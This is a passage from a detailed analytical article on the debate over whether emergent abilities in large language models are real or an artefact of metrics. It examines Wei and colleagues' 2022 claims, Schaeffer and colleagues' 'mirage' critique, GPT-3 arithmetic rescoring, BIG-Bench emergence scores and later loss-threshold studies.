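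The outside researchers also had no repeated runs, in which a developer trains the same size of model several times from different random starting points. With one run per size, if a 13B model does much better than a 6.7B model, part of the difference may be due to luck. Repeated runs would show how much scores vary at a fixed size and whether the jump always comes at the same size. Wei and colleagues' graphs also have a single point per model, so the original claim lacked this evidence too.

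Insiders' main advantage over outside researchers was access to token probabilities. Outsiders could not repeat Wei and colleagues' LaMDA loss measurements on PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla. They could do more with GPT-3, because OpenAI's older interface could return log probabilities. OpenAI's July 2023 announcement, *GPT-4 API general availability*, still lists these as missing from the newer chat interface. Researchers can use such probabilities to calculate success rates far too small to measure by sampling, but the arithmetic tests that Schaeffer and colleagues published use generated answers instead.

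### Who was an outsider?

The two sides had institutional ties. Nine of the 2022 paper's 16 authors were at Google, three at DeepMind, one at the University of North Carolina and three at Stanford (Rishi Bommasani, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Percy Liang). All three critics were in Stanford's computer science department. They thank Hashimoto, among others, for discussion and feedback on their findings, and list Google, US government agencies and the Sloan Foundation among their funders.

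The idea also came partly from a class that Schaeffer and colleagues were taking. The professors discussed emergent abilities, Schaeffer led the questioning, and the answers did not satisfy them. The group was not set up to audit Google's work. Miranda told the website AIhub in 2024 that Schaeffer was on a temporary rotation in the lab when they began.

Both sides reanalyzed existing results. Wei and colleagues describe their 2022 paper as a survey of such results, with no new models. The sides differed in their access to models, since several of the 2022 authors worked for the companies that had built LaMDA, PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla. Even that access had limits. Wei and colleagues point out that nobody had tested every difference between PaLM 62B and earlier models, because the computation would have cost too much.

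Both papers treat access as a scientific problem. Wei and colleagues hoped that researchers would find ways to produce the same abilities in smaller models, so that more people could study them. In the May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues warned that "scientific progress can be hampered when models and their outputs are not made public". The final version changes "made public" to "made available", a weaker request that a company could meet by giving researchers controlled access. It also adds a limitations section that names PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla as models the team could not query.

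### OpenAI withdraws the GPT-3 models

The critics soon lost the access they had. On 6 July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would retire the GPT-3 and InstructGPT models, and it shut them down on 4 January 2024, less than ten months after the date in the critics' footnote. The company wanted to free computing capacity and concentrate on its chat interface, which by then accounted for 97 percent of its customers' GPT usage. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, customers of Microsoft's cloud service who had set up the models before the announcement could use them until 14 June 2024.

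OpenAI replaced the four original models with two. It said that requests for Ada or Babbage would automatically go to a new model called babbage-002, and requests for Curie or Davinci to davinci-002. Anyone who reran an old experiment under the four original names would therefore have plotted results from only two models under four labels. Microsoft retired both replacements in January 2025. OpenAI scheduled them for shutdown on 28 September 2026 and by November no longer listed them among its upcoming shutdowns, so they have presumably gone too. OpenAI says that some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, but it does not promise this for GPT-3.

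Without such an arrangement, nobody outside OpenAI can ask the four models a new question. Researchers can still rescore any saved answers, but they can't enlarge the test, try longer sums or collect missing token probabilities. They can also run the same experiment on open models, which anyone can download and keep. That would test the general argument about metrics, but it wouldn't settle whether Schaeffer and colleagues measured GPT-3 correctly.

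## Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues chose two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition because earlier papers had presented GPT-3's arithmetic as a prominent case of emergence. They tested the four available model sizes at both temperatures, with two solved examples in each prompt, and plotted a separate curve for each target answer length from 1 to 5.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" makes three predictions. First, scoring the same answers by token edit distance instead of exact match (which the paper calls accuracy) should replace the jump with steady improvement. Second, a larger test should show that even small models sometimes get the whole answer right. Third, as answers get longer, exact match should fall geometrically, while edit distance should grow roughly in proportion to length. The paper reports that all three held.

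### The same answers under two metrics

Under exact match, the models showed the familiar jump on both tasks when the answer had four or five digits. Schaeffer and colleagues then calculated the edit distance for the same answers. The average distance shrank as the models grew, without a comparable jump.

Keeping the answers fixed is the strongest part of the design, because only the scoring differs between the two curves. If the team had collected new answers for the second metric, the curves could also have differed because of the questions, the prompts or random sampling. Doubts about the exact size or version of each model don't affect the comparison, because both curves come from the same models. Exact match is the share of answers with an edit distance of zero, so the answers that produced the jump also contained the more gradual improvement.

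The claim that performance improved with scale is less secure, because it depends on which versions the team queried. Brown and colleagues reported that the original 175B model scored 14 percent on four-digit addition with one solved example and 25.5 percent with many. On two-digit multiplication, it scored 27.4 percent with one example and 29.2 percent with many. Berti and colleagues read the largest model's scores in the critics' graphs as close to 100 percent for answers of three to five digits. If that reading is right, the largest model was probably an InstructGPT version, and some of its lead over the smaller models may have come from further training rather than size.

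A steady fall in edit distance also doesn't show that models learn addition gradually. Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3's errors often came from failing to carry a 1. Suppose that a small model writes random digits, a medium one adds each column correctly but never carries, and a large one also carries. On random four-digit sums, the average edit distance in digits would fall from about 4 to about 1.5 to 0, while exact match would rise from almost 0 to 17 percent to 100 percent. The edit distances look like steady progress, even though carrying is a separate skill that the medium model lacks completely.

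### How smooth are four points?

Schaeffer and colleagues describe the improvement under edit distance as smooth, continuous and predictable. Results from four models can show that the average distance shrinks from each size to the next and that the improvement doesn't all come at the last step, but not that it is continuous. This is especially true across the gap left by the missing 13B model, which covers just over half of the graph's logarithmic horizontal axis.

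"Predictable" is an even stronger claim. To support it, the team could have fitted their formula to the three smaller models, forecast the 175B model's edit distance and checked it against the result. The formula has only two adjustable constants, so the forecast could have failed. The team reports no such test, only that the curves match their mathematical model "qualitatively". Berti and colleagues object that no error bounds or statistical tests support the match. They also see irregularities in several of the edit-distance curves, including those for four- and five-digit sums.

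We should expect some irregularity with only one training run per size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when small models were trained to add from many random starting points, their results fell into separate clusters. This happened even under a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer. If GPT-3's training was similarly sensitive to chance, another run at any of the four sizes could have produced a different score.

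*Agentic Large Language Models* reproduces the graph as evidence that cross-entropy loss or token probability follows a smooth power law across scales. The experiment can't support that claim, because Schaeffer and colleagues scored the text that the models wrote and measured neither quantity.

### Testing small models on more questions

To test their second prediction, Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions and kept exact match as the metric. All four models scored above chance on both tasks. This is direct evidence that the smaller models have some of the ability, and it doesn't depend on giving partial credit.

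Beating chance is also a low standard. A model that always answered 10,999, the most common sum of two four-digit numbers, would be right once in 9,000 questions. A model could easily beat that rate and still be useless for addition. Schaeffer and colleagues don't state how many questions they used or what rate they counted as chance, so readers can't work out how far above chance the smallest model scored.

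Rare successes may also come from a few easy questions. About 2.2 percent of all pairs of two-digit numbers include a 10. A model that had learned only to put a zero after the other number would score about 2.2 percent on two-digit multiplication, far above chance. A researcher would need to know which questions the small models got right to distinguish this from a weak general skill, but the published curves give only averages.

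The graph for this test has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 0.1 to 1 percent takes up the same height as a rise from 10 to 100 percent. Berti and colleagues argue that this hides a jump in accuracy. By their reading, exact-match accuracy on the longer answers still rises from under 10 percent in the smaller models to nearly 100 percent in the largest, and they ask why that is not a significant jump.

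Their objection is fair to the figure's caption, where Schaeffer and colleagues write that the claimed abilities "evaporate" with better statistics. It is weaker against the prediction that exact match would improve as it should if token errors fell smoothly, because that improvement includes a late, steep climb on an ordinary axis. Testing on more questions made the low scores visible, but the jump to the high score was just as large.

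### Longer answers

The prediction about length is the most demanding of the three, because a model's score on one-token answers fixes its expected score at every other length. If a model gets 70 percent of one-token answers right, its exact match should be 49 percent for two tokens, 34 for three, 24 for four and 17 for five. Its expected edit distance should rise by 0.3 with each added token. Schaeffer and colleagues report that exact match fell approximately geometrically and edit distance grew approximately linearly. They plot results at both temperatures but don't discuss the difference. Their formulas assume random draws, which fits temperature 1 better than temperature 0.

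The comparison between lengths is hard to interpret because the paper does not explain where the shorter targets came from. The sum of two 4-digit numbers always has four or five digits, and the product of two 2-digit numbers always has three or four. The team may have included smaller numbers, as Brown and colleagues did when they gave 9923 plus 617 as an example of four-digit addition, or they may have scored only part of each answer.

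If the short targets came from smaller numbers, the longer answers belonged to harder questions, and exact match would fall with length even if errors did not compound from token to token. Also, when two 4-digit numbers add up to a 5-digit number, the first digit is always 1, so it isn't another independent chance to make a mistake. The unit of length is somewhat unclear too, because the main text describes the targets in digits and the appendix defines length in tokens. An approximately geometric fall is consistent with the critics' model, but these complications make it weaker support for that model.

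### Should a nearly correct sum get credit?

Wei had already replied in May 2023, within weeks of the preprint, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Wei accepted that some tasks improve smoothly under another metric but denied that this made emergence less significant. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38 and nothing else. The answer 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei thought that giving it partial credit wouldn't help test whether a model can add, and that any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. Wei also wanted benchmark scores to reflect the behaviour people care about, because researchers work to raise those scores.

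Schaeffer had complained of the opposite fault. He called metrics like exact match "very harsh judges" in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a Stanford HAI article about the paper. Exact match gives zero both to an answer that is off by one digit and to one that is off by a billion.

Edit distance doesn't solve that problem, because it also ignores the size of an error. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. The answer 2724 is wrong by 7,000 but needs only one edit. The answer 9714, which a person would get by forgetting to carry the 1 from the last column, also needs one edit. Both answers earn the same partial credit, though only 9714 looks like addition that nearly worked. An answer of 9999 where 10000 is correct is off by one but needs five edits.

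Credit for individual digits can also reward something other than the skill being tested. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* found that Llama 2 models can get the first digit of a long product right but miss the last digit, which is much easier to compute. The paper argues that the correct first digit is unlikely to come from a learned multiplication algorithm, because language models probably can't multiply large numbers in general without breaking the problem into steps. A rough estimate of the product could be enough to get the first digit right. An early improvement in edit distance might therefore come from better estimates, or just from answers of the right length.

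OpenAI researchers had found more meaningful signs of partial progress before the dispute began. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports the probabilities that GPT-3 models of different sizes gave to possible answers to 6 times 4. The smallest models gave higher probabilities to small numbers near those in the question. Somewhat larger ones put some probability on multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest gave 24 a high probability. This is only one question, but the intermediate answers are mathematically related to the right one. A digit-by-digit edit distance would give no credit for 18, a multiple of 6, because it shares no digits with 24.

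Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that continuous or linear metrics are probably better for forecasting, but they did not argue that everyone should stop using exact match. They said researchers who prefer it may need much more test data, and they conceded in their limitations section that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences. In the AIhub interview, Miranda advised researchers to know which metric they care about and not to be surprised by a jump if it rewards only exact answers. He also defended partial credit, noting that school students still get some marks when they forget to carry a one. But edit distance uses only the final answer, while a teacher can also see the student's working.

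Neither Wei nor the critics deny that the largest GPT-3 model got far more sums exactly right than the smaller ones, or that smaller models can improve before their exact scores show it. They disagree mainly about which of these facts should decide whether an ability is emergent. A model that gets four digits out of five right still fails as a calculator, but those four digits may be valuable to someone who wants a warning that a working calculator is coming.

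Part of the dispute is factual and concerns how far the arithmetic result generalizes. Wei pointed to a BIG-Bench task of transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, where the loss itself has a large kink. Wei also asked for evidence that a smooth score on small models can predict the exact score of a larger one, which the GPT-3 experiment was not designed to provide.

Because the critics made no forecast, they can also be accused of hindsight. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that benchmark designers had chosen accuracy before they knew how models would scale, whereas the critics chose edit distance afterwards to explain the jumps away. Another replied that partial credit is an obvious idea, and predicted that the same smooth metrics would keep showing gradual progress on most benchmarks. The critics' derivation does justify using edit distance, which is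 roughly proportional to the token error rate. But the critics already knew the shape of GPT-3's published curves when they chose it, so new models would provide a stronger test.

### The logarithmic axis and the missing sizes

Wei also answered the objection that graphs of emergence can make a gradual rise look steep because they usually plot model size on a logarithmic scale, which squeezes the largest models together. Wei redrew the arithmetic graph from the 2022 paper on a linear scale and found that the rise from 7B to 13B was still visible, though harder to read. Wei defended the logarithmic scale as the natural default because developers increase model size by multiplication. Each PaLM model, for example, is about eight times as large as the one before.

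GPT-3 scored about 1, 8 and 80 percent on three-digit addition at 6.7B, 13B and 175B parameters, and where the jump appears depends on the horizontal axis. On a linear axis, the steeper part is the rise to 13B, at about 1.1 percentage points per billion parameters, compared with 0.4 after that. On a logarithmic axis, the steeper part is the rise to 175B, at about 19 points per doubling of parameters, compared with 7 before that. However, changing the horizontal axis cannot remove a flat stretch at the start of a curve, because models with the same score stay at the same height on any horizontal scale.

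The vertical axis can make a larger difference. Wei reported that the curve keeps its shape when the error rate is plotted on a logarithmic scale, and chose errors because accuracy is often zero, which has no logarithm. Schaeffer and colleagues asked more questions to avoid the zeros, then plotted accuracy on a logarithmic scale. The two scales stretch opposite ends of the curve. For the three scores above, the step from 8 to 80 percent is about 20 times as tall as the step from 1 to 8 percent on the error scale, but the two steps are nearly the same height on the accuracy scale.

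Another objection is that the jumps would disappear if researchers tested enough models of intermediate size. It seems unlikely, for instance, that a model with 1,000,000 parameters would score 50 percent and one with 1,000,001 would score 90. Wei called this reasonable in theory but replied that developers don't train models at such fine intervals. Even if they did and the curve proved smooth up close, scores would stay flat up to some size and then climb, and nobody could predict the climb from the flat part. Wei contrasted this with GPT-4, whose loss on some evaluations OpenAI could predict from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

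This reply drops the claim that abilities appear instantly but keeps the claim that they are hard to predict, which is closer to the 2022 definition. It still depends on the small models' scores being flat, which the critics' larger tests can check. If small models score above zero and improve with size, researchers can extrapolate from that trend, even under exact match. Wei's post discusses metrics, axes and model sizes, but not the size of the test.

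## The BIG-Bench survey and the vision experiments

GPT-3's arithmetic is only one skill in one model family, so Schaeffer and colleagues used the published BIG-Bench results to test whether metrics also explain jumps in models they could not query. They reasoned that a real jump in ability should appear under every reasonable metric, while jumps caused by scoring should cluster under a few.

### A score for sudden jumps

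To search the results systematically, they took BIG-Bench's breakthroughness indicator and renamed it the emergence score. For a model family with its scores listed in order of model size, it is

emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median squared step)

A step is the difference between the scores of two models of neighbouring sizes. The sign is positive if the best score comes from a larger model than the worst score does, and negative otherwise. One huge step hardly affects the median, so if a model family's scores stay flat and then jump, a large range is divided by a small typical step. BIG-Bench's linearity indicator has the same numerator, but its denominator uses the mean squared step, which a jump increases.

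| Series | Scores at six sizes (percent) | Range | Root median squared step | Emergence score | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 50 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Jumping | 10, 11, 10, 11, 12, 60 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 2.3 |

The smooth series gets 5 because it has five equal steps. Thirteen models that improved just as evenly would get 12, so scores aren't comparable between families with different numbers of models. With only three models, the score fails because the median of two squared steps is also their mean, which gives a steady rise 2 and a sudden leap at the end only 1.4. PaLM came in three sizes, and 42 of the 67 BIG-Bench tasks on Wei's list first beat chance in a PaLM model.

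The formula also ignores how far apart the models are in size. If GPT-3's score on a task rose by the same amount with every doubling in size, its eight models would get 9.3 instead of 7, because of the gap between 13B and 175B. Small models also often score exactly zero under exact string match, and if more than half the steps in score are zero, the formula divides by zero.

Chance in training also affects the score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* applies both indicators to small networks that learned to count or add from different random starting points, and uses them to pick out the networks that improved most abruptly and most steadily.

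### Counting jumps by metric

Each BIG-Bench task has a preferred metric. Schaeffer and colleagues found possible emergence under at most 5 of the 39 metrics. Because a high emergence score only suggests a jump, they also checked Wei's hand-made list, where jumps appeared under 4 of the 39. Two of those, multiple choice grade and exact string match, accounted for over 92 percent of the listed cases.

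The small number of metrics is less striking given their names. Seven of the 39 refer to bias or stereotypes, and there is no particular reason to expect a larger model to score higher on those. Four others are versions of accuracy. Brian King (2024), who wrote up the paper for the Austin ML Journal Club, noticed that plain "accuracy" showed no emergence, although the critics had presented it as a metric prone to emergence. He also couldn't tell what emergence score counted as "possible" emergence.

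A metric can also show no jumps because scores on it never improve, so the absence of a jump is not evidence of growth. Stanford HAI's article on the paper missed this when it reported that 25 of 29 metrics revealed "continuous, linear growth". The final paper also counts 39 metrics, not 29.

### The missing denominator

Schaeffer and colleagues do not say how many BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics, so the 92 percent is hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues found a figure of 93 percent for experiment records, but it also includes ROUGE, so it is only a rough guide.

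*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), a paper on writing prompts automatically, provides a closer estimate. Its researchers wanted a manageable selection from BIG-Bench's 212 tasks. They dropped tasks that run their own code, then tasks with subtasks, with fewer than 150 examples or without a human baseline. Of the 67 that remained, 57 used multiple choice or exact match, which is 85 percent. (Wei's list also has 67 BIG-Bench tasks, but it is a different set.)

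If the critics' 92 percent refers to the 67 tasks on Wei's list, then at least 62 of those tasks used the two metrics. We would expect 57 if the metric made no difference, and chance alone would produce an excess that large about one time in 20.

The 85 percent figure leaves out the 42 BIG-Bench tasks that run their own code and can report any score their creators choose, so the true share across BIG-Bench could be lower. If none of those 42 used either metric, the share would be about 68 percent, and we would expect only 46 of the listed tasks to use them. The comparison would then favour the critics much more, because about 43 percent of the tasks under the two metrics would have jumped, compared with 7 percent of the rest. With a share of 85 percent, the figures are 34 and 16 percent.

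So jumps were probably more common under the two metrics, by a factor of between two and six. But the other metrics were used on different tasks. Translating a sentence differs from choosing one of four answers in many ways besides the scoring, and a count by preferred metric can't separate the effect of the scoring from the effects of those other differences. The choice of tasks also varied by model family. DeepMind's paper on Gopher, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), reports results on 62 BIG-Bench tasks, all multiple choice, so any jump in those results had to fall under a multiple-choice metric.

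Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench often scores a task under several metrics, and infer that the jumps seen under some metrics don't appear under the others. To establish this, they would need to compare metrics on the same task.

### Rescoring LaMDA

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" compared metrics using LaMDA's recorded outputs, which were available through BIG-Bench. It selected tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped with model size under the multiple choice grade metric. When the same outputs were scored with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

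It is still unclear what improved so smoothly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that a better Brier score need not mean a better grasp of the task. On a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on A has an average Brier score of 1.5, if the squared errors on all four options are added up. A model that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, which is twice as good because lower is better, but neither model has learned anything about the questions.

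If larger models in a family only became less overconfident, their Brier scores would improve smoothly while their answers stayed at chance. This could have happened with LaMDA, because Wei and colleagues had found that its larger models gave less extreme probabilities.

The same 2024 paper compares the critics' LaMDA curves with random guessing. The graph covers four tasks: two with two options per question, one with four and one with five. If the critics averaged the squared errors over the options, as the height of the curves suggests, a model that spreads its probability evenly would score 0.25 on the two-option tasks, 0.1875 on the four-option task and 0.16 on the five-option task. Only the largest LaMDA model did better than these scores. The paper presents this as support for emergence.

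That conclusion goes too far, because a model can score worse than an even spread of probabilities would and still pick the right answer more often than chance. Suppose a model answering two-option questions always assigns a probability of 0.9 to one option, and that option is correct 55 percent of the time. Its Brier score is 0.37, worse than the 0.25 of an even spread. To remove the effect of overconfidence, a researcher could adjust each model's probabilities to match how often it is right, then compare the scores again. The critics' test shows that the jump depends on the metric, but it doesn't show that the smaller models were gradually learning to tell right answers from wrong ones.

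### Jumps that remain under other metrics

Wei replied with two counterexamples from the appendix to the 2022 paper. One is a kink in LaMDA's loss on BIG-Bench's phonetic transliteration task, at the model size where the task score began to rise sharply. Wei considered this kink hard to predict. On modified arithmetic, by contrast, the loss was slightly smoother than the task score.

The kink is a more serious problem for the critics than another jump in exact match would be, because their derivation assumes that loss falls smoothly. They mention a rival theory by Ethan Caballero and co-authors, in which a scaling law can have breaks, and accept that some abilities may "genuinely be abruptly appearing".

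But model size may not be the only cause of the kink. According to Wei and colleagues' model inventory, the LaMDA models from 1.1B to 29B parameters were each trained on 132 to 142 billion tokens, the 69B model on 292 billion, and the 137B model on 674 billion. The task score rose sharply at the 69B model, which was also trained on more than twice as much text as any smaller one. The extra text still counts as scale under the 2022 definition, because it adds to training compute. The critics' formula, however, treats loss as a function of parameters alone, and a change in the amount of data could bend that curve.

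In the other counterexample, three tasks with written answers jumped at the same scale even under metrics that give partial credit. Wei and colleagues plotted BLEU and ROUGE, which measure overlapping words, and BLEURT, a trained model that rates how similar two texts are. They left out word unscrambling and another task on copying words because credit for matching words makes little sense for those tasks.

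One possible answer, given in the critics' own appendix, is that BLEU and ROUGE are sharp metrics too. BLEU checks how many single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words match a reference answer, then takes the geometric mean of the four results. A three-word output scores zero even if it is perfect, because it contains no run of four. For longer answers, if each word is right with probability p, independently of the others, BLEU against one reference is roughly p^2.5. That gives 0.05 when p is 0.3, 0.18 when p is 0.5, 0.41 when p is 0.7 and 0.77 when p is 0.9. BLEU therefore rises faster as p increases, though it accelerates less than exact match does on a five-token answer.

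The case against ROUGE is weaker. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the version in BIG-Bench can combine matches from several reference answers, which helps accurate models most, and in their simulations the score falls sharply as errors increase. ROUGE can't combine matches this way when there is only one reference. If a model's only mistakes are then wrong words, its score is at least the share of correct words, so a model that gets 10 percent of words wrong still scores at least 0.9. Schaeffer and colleagues do not analyse BLEURT.

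This answer could also be circular. If a metric counts as sharp whenever a jump appears under it, no jump could contradict the critics. They avoid this with BLEU and ROUGE by deriving the sharpness from the formula, and the transliteration loss needs a different explanation. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that jumps remain in the literature even with continuous metrics or one-step predictions, and that "we can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage".

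### Could chance explain the list?

Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that some published jumps are flukes. Anyone who examines enough curves will find a few that jump by chance, and researchers who report only those fail to correct for multiple comparisons. They count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, and give the total as about 10⁶ combinations.

The three numbers multiply to 88,000. Even that overstates the number of published curves, because the whole benchmark has 39 preferred metrics but each task has only one. The 220 tasks and 10 families therefore give at most 2,200 combinations, and fewer in practice, since not every family was tested on every task. Ye and colleagues found usable records for only six families.

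The error matters because it makes chance seem a much more plausible explanation. To get 67 false jumps by chance, about 0.007 percent of combinations would have to produce one if there were a million, 0.08 percent if there were 88,000, and 3 percent if there were 2,200. The paper claims only that at least one accidental jump is likely. That could well be true of 2,200 curves, but one accidental jump would hardly affect the case for emergence.

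A model is more likely to get a high score by luck on a small test. On 32 four-option questions, a model that guesses gets at least 13 right, or 41 percent, about one time in 26. On 1,000 questions, it would practically never reach 41 percent. BIG-Bench's logical arguments task has only 32 questions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* leaves out figure-of-speech detection, another task from the 2022 collection, because its test set is too small and the results vary too much.

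A second high score from a larger model would make a fluke less likely, but often there was no larger model. On Wei's list, 48 of the 67 BIG-Bench tasks first beat chance in the largest GPT-3, LaMDA or PaLM model, so the evidence for each of those jumps depends on the last point of the curve. Arithmetic is a stronger case, because scores jumped in both GPT-3 and LaMDA. Flukes may therefore account for some entries on the list, especially those from small tests, but they are a poor explanation for the best-known ones.

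### Making jumps in image models

In their last set of experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues trained small image networks and tried to produce jumps. They chose vision because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported sudden abilities there. In each experiment, they showed that a family of networks improved smoothly under one metric and then applied a harsher one.

They began with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to reconstruct it. They trained these on CIFAR100, a collection of small natural photographs, and varied the number of units in the narrow middle layer. The average squared error between the original and the reconstruction fell smoothly as the networks grew. The team then defined a new metric, the share of test images whose error is below a cutoff such as 0.004. If the error on one image falls from 0.008 to 0.006, 0.005 and 0.0039 in successive networks,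 the image counts as a failure three times and then as a success. When many images cross the cutoff at around the same network size, the share jumps. The team reports this effect only for particular cutoffs.

The next experiment trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to classify handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, presented as sequences of images and labels. Accuracy on single images rose gradually with network size, but when the team gave credit only if the network classified every image in a sequence correctly, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. If accuracy on one image rises from 50 to 90 percent and errors are independent, the chance of classifying three images correctly rises from 12.5 to 73 percent.

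The team applied the same rule to LeNet networks, a simple design for image recognition, using handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The appendix text describes groups of one to five digits, but the graph shows groups of six, eight and ten. A network with 90 percent accuracy per digit gets all ten right only 35 percent of the time, while one with 99 percent accuracy gets all ten right 90 percent of the time. The jump looks even sharper when the graph includes only a few network sizes.

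The MNIST result follows almost entirely from arithmetic. The digits in a group are independent, so the group score is the single-digit accuracy raised to a power, and anyone could draw the curve without training a network. The other two experiments add more because errors on different images in the Omniglot sequences could have been related, and the autoencoder result depended on how errors varied from image to image. Both show that real networks, not just an idealised formula, can produce curves like the published ones.

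None of the three experiments shows that a metric created the jumps in GPT-3 or PaLM. The team had measured that its image networks improved smoothly, but whether the language models did is still in dispute. The team also chose its metrics to produce jumps, whereas exact match and multiple choice were standard long before anyone plotted these curves. It did not try the reverse experiment of taking networks that do acquire a skill suddenly and checking whether a smooth metric makes the change look gradual.

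## Tests that required training new language models

Rescoring old answers can show that a jump depends on the metric, but not how a model came to give those answers. Researchers who train their own language models can get the checkpoints, model sizes and repeated runs that the Stanford team lacked, and can compare a network's internals before and after a score rises. Several groups have done some of this since 2023 and found abrupt changes that remained under a continuous metric.

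### A threshold in the training loss

In 2024, Zhengxiao Du, Aohan Zeng and two colleagues published the first major counter-evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained three main models, with 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested the checkpoints on 12 benchmarks.

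Du and colleagues plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size. On eight benchmarks, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, the maths word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. Checkpoints with the same loss had about the same score, regardless of model size.

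To test the critics' explanation, the team rescored MMLU and C-Eval under two continuous metrics. The average probability on the correct option began to rise at the same loss threshold as accuracy. The Brier score improved before that threshold, but only after it did the score become better than 0.75, which is what a model gets by giving four options equal probability. It is hard to attribute the earlier flat stretch in the correct-option probability to the metric, because a gain on any question would raise the average unless losses elsewhere cancelled it. A small test set doesn't explain it either, since MMLU has 14,042 questions.

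Scores rose gradually after the threshold, so the result does not show a sudden jump. Du and colleagues did not report continuous metrics for the two sets of word problems, where a model must get a whole chain of reasoning right and exact-match scoring could easily delay the rise. The evidence for the threshold also comes from only three training runs. The team trained 28 smaller models too, on up to 500 billion tokens each, but all of them stayed near chance on the four benchmarks.

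This evidence came from people who develop language models. Du and Zeng list affiliations with Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, a Chinese model developer that helped fund the work. All four researchers had worked on GLM-130B, an earlier bilingual model. Training the 32B model alone took 20 days on 2,048 A100 processors, or about 980,000 processor-hours. A developer may profit from the belief that larger models will gain new abilities, but the paper warns that nothing guarantees further thresholds at larger scales.

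Outsiders could not have repeated the test on the open models that Du and colleagues considered. The largest Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta had not released LLaMA's checkpoints. The team had to read LLaMA's losses and scores off graphs in Meta's paper, and those graphs covered only easier tasks. Most points again fell on a single curve, but those from early in the 65B model's training did not, and the team could not find out why without the checkpoints.

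### Emergence redefined by loss

Du and colleagues proposed that an ability is emergent if it is absent in models with higher pre-training loss and present in models with lower loss. This replaces model size with loss in the 2022 definition, which fits the evidence better. For example, LLaMA-13B beat the much larger GPT-3 175B on MMLU with less training compute because it was trained on more text, which was also better filtered.

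The new definition also explains why thresholds in size appear. For a fixed number of training tokens, the loss is L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters and N₀ is a constant. A model reaches a threshold loss η when N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α). If η is 2.2, α is 0.3, and more training text lowers L∞ from 1.8 to 1.7, the model needs only about half as many parameters to reach the threshold.

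The definition is hard to apply across developers because loss depends on the training text and on how the tokenizer splits it. Another developer therefore can't look for the same abilities at a loss of 2.2. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites later evidence that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities at equal loss, even when their architectures differ.

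The definition doesn't require an ability to appear sharply or unpredictably, the two properties that Schaeffer and colleagues dispute. A bend at a known loss could be predictable, but predicting where the bend will occur before any model has passed it is a separate problem.

### Knowledge or answer format?

The bend on MMLU may come more from the exam's format than its content. In the standard version, the prompt lists four answers labelled A to D and the model must produce the right letter. A model could give the right answer the highest probability in ordinary text but be unable to connect it to a letter. The cloze version avoids this problem by leaving out the list and comparing the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer.

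Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7B models on 210 billion tokens each and tested them on both versions of the exam. The models averaged 25.9 percent with letters, which is close to guessing, and 37.5 percent with the cloze version, so they already had some knowledge that the standard exam did not detect. Schaeffer and Koyejo, two of the three mirage authors, also co-wrote this study.

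Madaan and colleagues then trained a 13B model for longer. At around 800 billion tokens, its score on the standard exam jumped, both in accuracy and in the probability of the correct answer, and overtook the cloze score. As the critics would expect, the model's knowledge did not appear suddenly. But its ability to answer with letters did, even when measured with a continuous metric, which supports the other side.

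The gap between formats also appears on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared published scores on this benchmark. Mistral-7B scored between 54.9 and 60.0 percent in other evaluations, at least one of which used the cloze format, but 78.6 percent when the team tested it with letters. The cloze format doesn't measure only knowledge either, since it can't properly handle an option such as "none of the above". Strong models often do worse on it. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 60.6 percent on cloze MMLU and 78.7 percent on the standard version.

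The same thing could have happened in Du and colleagues' models. Before the threshold, the models may only have been learning to spread their probability evenly over the four letters. The turn at 2.2 would then mark the point where they learned to use the letters. Du and colleagues prefer to explain the turn by the difficulty of the questions. They point out that scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice prompt, improved from the beginning.

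The GSM8K results are better evidence against the format explanation, because GSM8K has no lettered options and its scores still began to rise at about the same loss. A sceptic would need one explanation for the exams and another, such as exact-match scoring, for the word problems, and both would have to account for a rise that starts near a loss of 2.2. A cloze test on the same checkpoints would show whether knowledge of the exam subjects had been growing before that threshold.

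### Hundreds of runs of the same model

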